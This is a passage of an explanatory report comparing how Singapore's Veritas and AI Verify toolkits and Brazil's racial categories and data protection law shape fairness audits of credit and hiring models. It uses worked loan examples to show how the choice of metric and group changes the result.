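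These principles don't tell a bank what to calculate. Gradient Institute's *Assessing AI fairness in finance* points out that they leave open what counts as systematic disadvantage and which metric, if any, should measure it. The institute belonged to Veritas, the consortium of banks, insurers and technology firms that MAS set up to put the principles into practice. Slides from a webinar at Télécom Paris (2021) list the five steps of the consortium's fairness method:

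1. Describe the system's objectives and context.
2. Examine the data and the model for unintended bias.
3. Measure disadvantage.
4. Justify the use of personal attributes.
5. Examine how the firm monitors and reviews the system.

The fourth step can justify keeping a personal attribute in a model. CNPLaw (2021), a Singapore law firm, describes a case study by the bank HSBC in which leaving nationality out of a credit model would have raised the rejection rate for foreign nationals. The bank therefore considered nationality a justified input.

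An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 300 loan applicants have short local credit histories. Of the 100 foreigners, 90% would repay, compared with 60% of the 200 citizens. A model that doesn't use nationality treats them as one group with a repayment rate of 70%, so a bank that requires 75% rejects them all. If the model uses nationality, the bank accepts the foreigners and still rejects the citizens. It then has to justify judging the citizens by their nationality, since 60% of them would have repaid.

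The consortium released its first toolkit in February 2022 with five white papers, according to an MAS announcement reprinted by Mondo Visione. Version 2.0 followed in June 2023, when the consortium had 31 members (Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit For Responsible Use* (2023)).

As in AIF360, users of the toolkit name a privileged group for each attribute. They can also choose a main fairness metric or let the software choose one. The credit example on the Veritas project page sets three options that seem to guide the software's choice: the concern is "eligible", the priority is "benefit" and the impact is "normal". A bank that mainly worries about creditworthy people missing out on loans would presumably pick these settings.

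The same example sets `fair_threshold` to 80, which looks like the American four-fifths rule written as a percentage. Any user can change this value. The FEAT principles don't name a metric, so they don't set a threshold for one.

The example's column names match a well-known dataset of credit card customers in Taiwan. The code treats marital status 1 (married) as privileged and 2 (single) as unprivileged, so customers with status 3 (other) are in neither group. A Singaporean bank that wants to compare its Chinese, Malay and Indian customers has to adapt the example, much as an Indian user has to adapt AIF360's American examples.

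After the tests, Veritas saves all the results in one JSON file. Unlike Nishpaksh, it also offers three corrections: reweighing, removing correlations and changing thresholds.

### AI Verify's three questions

AI Verify is a testing toolkit for all sectors. Singapore's government launched it in 2022, and the AI Verify Foundation now maintains it. To choose a metric, the user answers three questions, which the AI Verify Foundation adapted from the auditing toolkit Aequitas:

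1. Does fairness here mean equal representation, correct predictions or wrong predictions?
2. Which matters most: qualified or unqualified people, and whether they get the opportunity or miss out on it?
3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

In the foundation's hiring example, the user cares about correct predictions and about qualified candidates getting the job, and a person makes the final decision. These answers lead to a comparison of true positive rates.

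The first question, whether to compare correct or wrong predictions, doesn't affect the size of the gap between two groups, because each group's true positive rate and false negative rate always add up to 100%. The bank from the earlier examples has true positive rates of 80% and 60%, and false negative rates of 20% and 40%, so the gap for qualified applicants is 20 percentage points either way.

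The foundation explains that the answer to the third question determines whether the metric divides by the actual outcomes or by the model's predictions. If the user in the hiring example answered "yes" instead of "no", the metric would presumably be precision, which is 80% in both of the bank's groups, so the 20-point gap would disappear. The reasoning behind the question is also weak. Qualified applicants lose just as much from a wrongful refusal when a bank relies heavily on its model, and such a bank has more reason to count those refusals.

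The guide swaps the definitions of the false negative rate and the false positive rate. It defines the first as the share of errors among actual negatives and the second as the share among actual positives. A beginner who used this definition to calculate the bank's false negative rate would get 20% for group A and 10% for group B, and would conclude that A was worse off. The correct rates are 20% for A and 40% for B.

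AI Verify's own classification test does not require users to specify a privileged group or a threshold. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* shows that users can select several sensitive features and get a result for each combination of their values, as in Fairlearn's MetricFrame. Users have to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

AI Verify's main addition to what AIF360 and Fairlearn offer is reporting. The user opens a fairness template, drags charts and explanations onto a page, selects a model and its test results, and downloads the report as a PDF (AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Tests*). Version 2.0 also has checklists, including the Veritas checklist, on how the organisation developed and manages the system (AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*).

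### Building on existing software

Singapore's experience supports the idea that an official procedure can be an add-on to existing software. The Veritas team had already written its metrics when AI Verify, MAS and the testing company Resaro repackaged the toolkit as an AI Verify plugin. AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit* describes a function that converts old Veritas results to AI Verify's format, so banks can include them in the newer reports without repeating the tests. A similar add-on could produce a report for India's TEC from Fairlearn's results.

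Veritas doesn't seem to build on AIF360 or Fairlearn. Version 2.0.2's required packages, listed in openEuler's *python-veritastool*, include scikit-learn, pandas and SHAP, a library for explaining predictions, but no fairness toolkit. It could still contain code copied or adapted from one. AI Verify adopted Aequitas's decision tree and all of Veritas. The Singapore case therefore shows that a procedure can be built on a separate fairness library, but not that anyone has built one on AIF360 or Fairlearn.

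MAS has also begun to turn broad principles into supervisory expectations, issuing guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), firms must make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life and cover AI bought from other companies. How much each firm has to do depends on its risks.

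According to Digital Policy Alert, the part of the MAS guidelines on oversight and risk management systems takes effect on 7 October 2027, and the part on controls over the AI life cycle takes effect on 7 October 2028. When MAS published its draft in November 2025, it intended the guidelines to complement the FEAT principles (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*). The guidelines give banks a stronger reason to test for fairness, but their main expectations do not include a maximum gap between groups.

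### Brazil's five categories

Brazil's census asks people to state their own colour or race. The national statistics agency, IBGE, calculated these shares from the 2022 census:

| Category | Meaning | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Parda | Brown or mixed | 45.3% |
| Branca | White | 43.5% |
| Preta | Black | 10.2% |
| Indígena | Indigenous | 0.6% |
| Amarela | Of East Asian origin (literally "yellow") | 0.4% |

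Brazil has a short official list of racial categories that covers everybody, which auditors in India lack, but the categories are not entirely stable. Between 2010 and 2022, the white share of the population fell from 47.7% to 43.5% and the preta share rose from 7.6% to 10.2%. Births, deaths and migration are unlikely to explain all of a change this fast, so some people have probably started to choose a different category. A bank's measured gap could therefore change between two audits even if the bank treated every applicant as before.

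The analyst also has to decide whether to classify people by the race they declare or by how others see them. In Brazil, commissions for racial quotas in federal hiring can check a candidate's self-declared race against the candidate's appearance, and they sometimes disagree with the declaration. Self-declaration makes a bank's figures comparable with the census, but appearance may be more relevant if the concern is that a loan officer treats people differently on sight.

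Brazil's Racial Equality Statute of 2010 defines the Black population (*população negra*) as everyone who identifies as preta or parda. An analyst who merges these two categories, following the statute, gets a large group with a legal basis but can no longer see differences between preta and parda applicants.

### The same applicants in three toolkits

Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, distributed as in the census, and makes these decisions:

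| | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branca | 4,350 | 2,610 | 60% |
| Parda | 4,530 | 2,265 | 50% |
| Preta | 1,020 | 408 | 40% |
| Indígena | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Amarela | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The analyst's choice of groups leads to very different results:

| Toolkit and groups | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360: branca privileged, the other four pooled | −11.9 points | 0.802 |
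| AIF360: branca and amarela privileged, the other three pooled | −12.1 points | 0.798 |
| AIF360: branca compared with preta only | −20.0 points | 0.667 |
| Fairlearn: branca compared with preta and parda merged | 11.8 points | 0.803 |
| Fairlearn: all five groups | 40.0 points | 0.429 |

In AIF360, the analyst has to class amarela applicants as privileged or unprivileged. They are only 40 people out of 10,000, but moving them from one group to the other takes the ratio from just above 0.8 to just below it. Whether the bank passes an automatic check with a limit of 0.8 would therefore depend on the analyst's choice.

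Pooling also hides the preta rate of 40%, because there are more than four times as many parda applicants.

Fairlearn doesn't require the analyst to name a privileged group, but the analyst must decide how to handle very small groups. The 40-point gap comes entirely from the amarela and indígena applicants, who make up 1% of the total. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to 58 points. Dropping both groups gives a steadier figure of 20 points, the gap between branca and preta, but leaves Indigenous people out of the audit. Better options are to report their rate separately, with its interval, or to collect more data on them.

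To see preta and parda as one group in the What-If Tool, the analyst has to add a merged column before loading the data.

Analysts using any of the three toolkits must also decide how to handle people who don't answer the question. AIF360 deletes their rows by default. If the analyst records "no answer" as a category, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool treat it as a sixth group, while an AIF360 user also has to decide whether these people count as privileged.

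### What Brazilian law allows

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (Law 13,709 of 2018, in force since September 2020) classes racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data, unlike India's 2023 Act. Under Article 11, a firm needs specific and prominent consent to use such data for a specific purpose, with exceptions that include legal duties, public policy and studies by public or non-profit research bodies. A bank can't use sensitive data on the basis of its "legitimate interest", although it can use ordinary data on that basis.

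As in India, a bank that wants to audit its loans would therefore normally have to ask applicants their race. Guessing it from photographs or addresses probably wouldn't avoid the rules, because Article 11 also covers processing that reveals sensitive data and could harm the person.

Brazilian employers are in a better position to test for racial bias because Law 14,553 of April 2023 requires employment records to have a field for the worker's self-declared race. These records cover only people who were hired, but an employer also needs the race of rejected applicants to compute the selection rate for each racial group.

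Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means. If a firm refuses to explain its criteria because they are trade secrets, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The article doesn't specify a metric or a maximum gap, so the authority would face the same choices as the analyst above.

A general AI law could add further duties. Brazil's Senate passed bill 2338/2023, which would require impact assessments of high-risk systems, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president postponed a vote until the two houses had talked (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July the vote had moved to after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo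 legal*, 2026). On 1 October 2026 the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

A separate bill on consumers' rights deals with fairness testing more directly. The version a committee approved in June 2026 includes audits against algorithmic discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)).

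### India, Singapore and Brazil compared

| As of late 2026 | India | Singapore | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state record the categories? | Scheduled Castes and Tribes only; everyone's caste from the next census | Yes, race appears in identity records | Yes, self-declared in the census |
| Is there an official limit for a gap? | No fixed limit; the TEC standard links tolerance to risk | Not in the FEAT principles or AI Verify's fairness test | Not in the data protection law |
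| Is there an official report format? | Yes, in the voluntary TEC standard | Templates in AI Verify, also voluntary | Not for fairness tests |

Other countries, including Brazil, share part of India's problem with records. Brazil has counted its racial groups for much longer than India has planned to count all castes, yet a Brazilian bank may know no more about its applicants' race than an Indian bank knows about their caste. Census totals can show that preta people are missing from a bank's customers, but not how the bank treated those who applied. India does have a harder problem with the number of categories, because thousands of castes don't fit in a table as easily as Brazil's five racial groups.

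The report format has proved the easiest gap to fill. India and Singapore have both filled it with templates, and Brazil could adapt the AI Verify template without changing any of the metrics.

None of the three countries has settled on a numerical pass mark. This is defensible, because a gap that is tolerable in marketing may be unacceptable in hospital care. But it lets the organisation under test choose its own pass mark. If Veritas's setting of 80 means a ratio of 0.80, the bank from the earlier examples, with a ratio of 0.60, fails at 80 and passes at 50. Readers of a report that gives only the verdict would not know which setting the bank had used.
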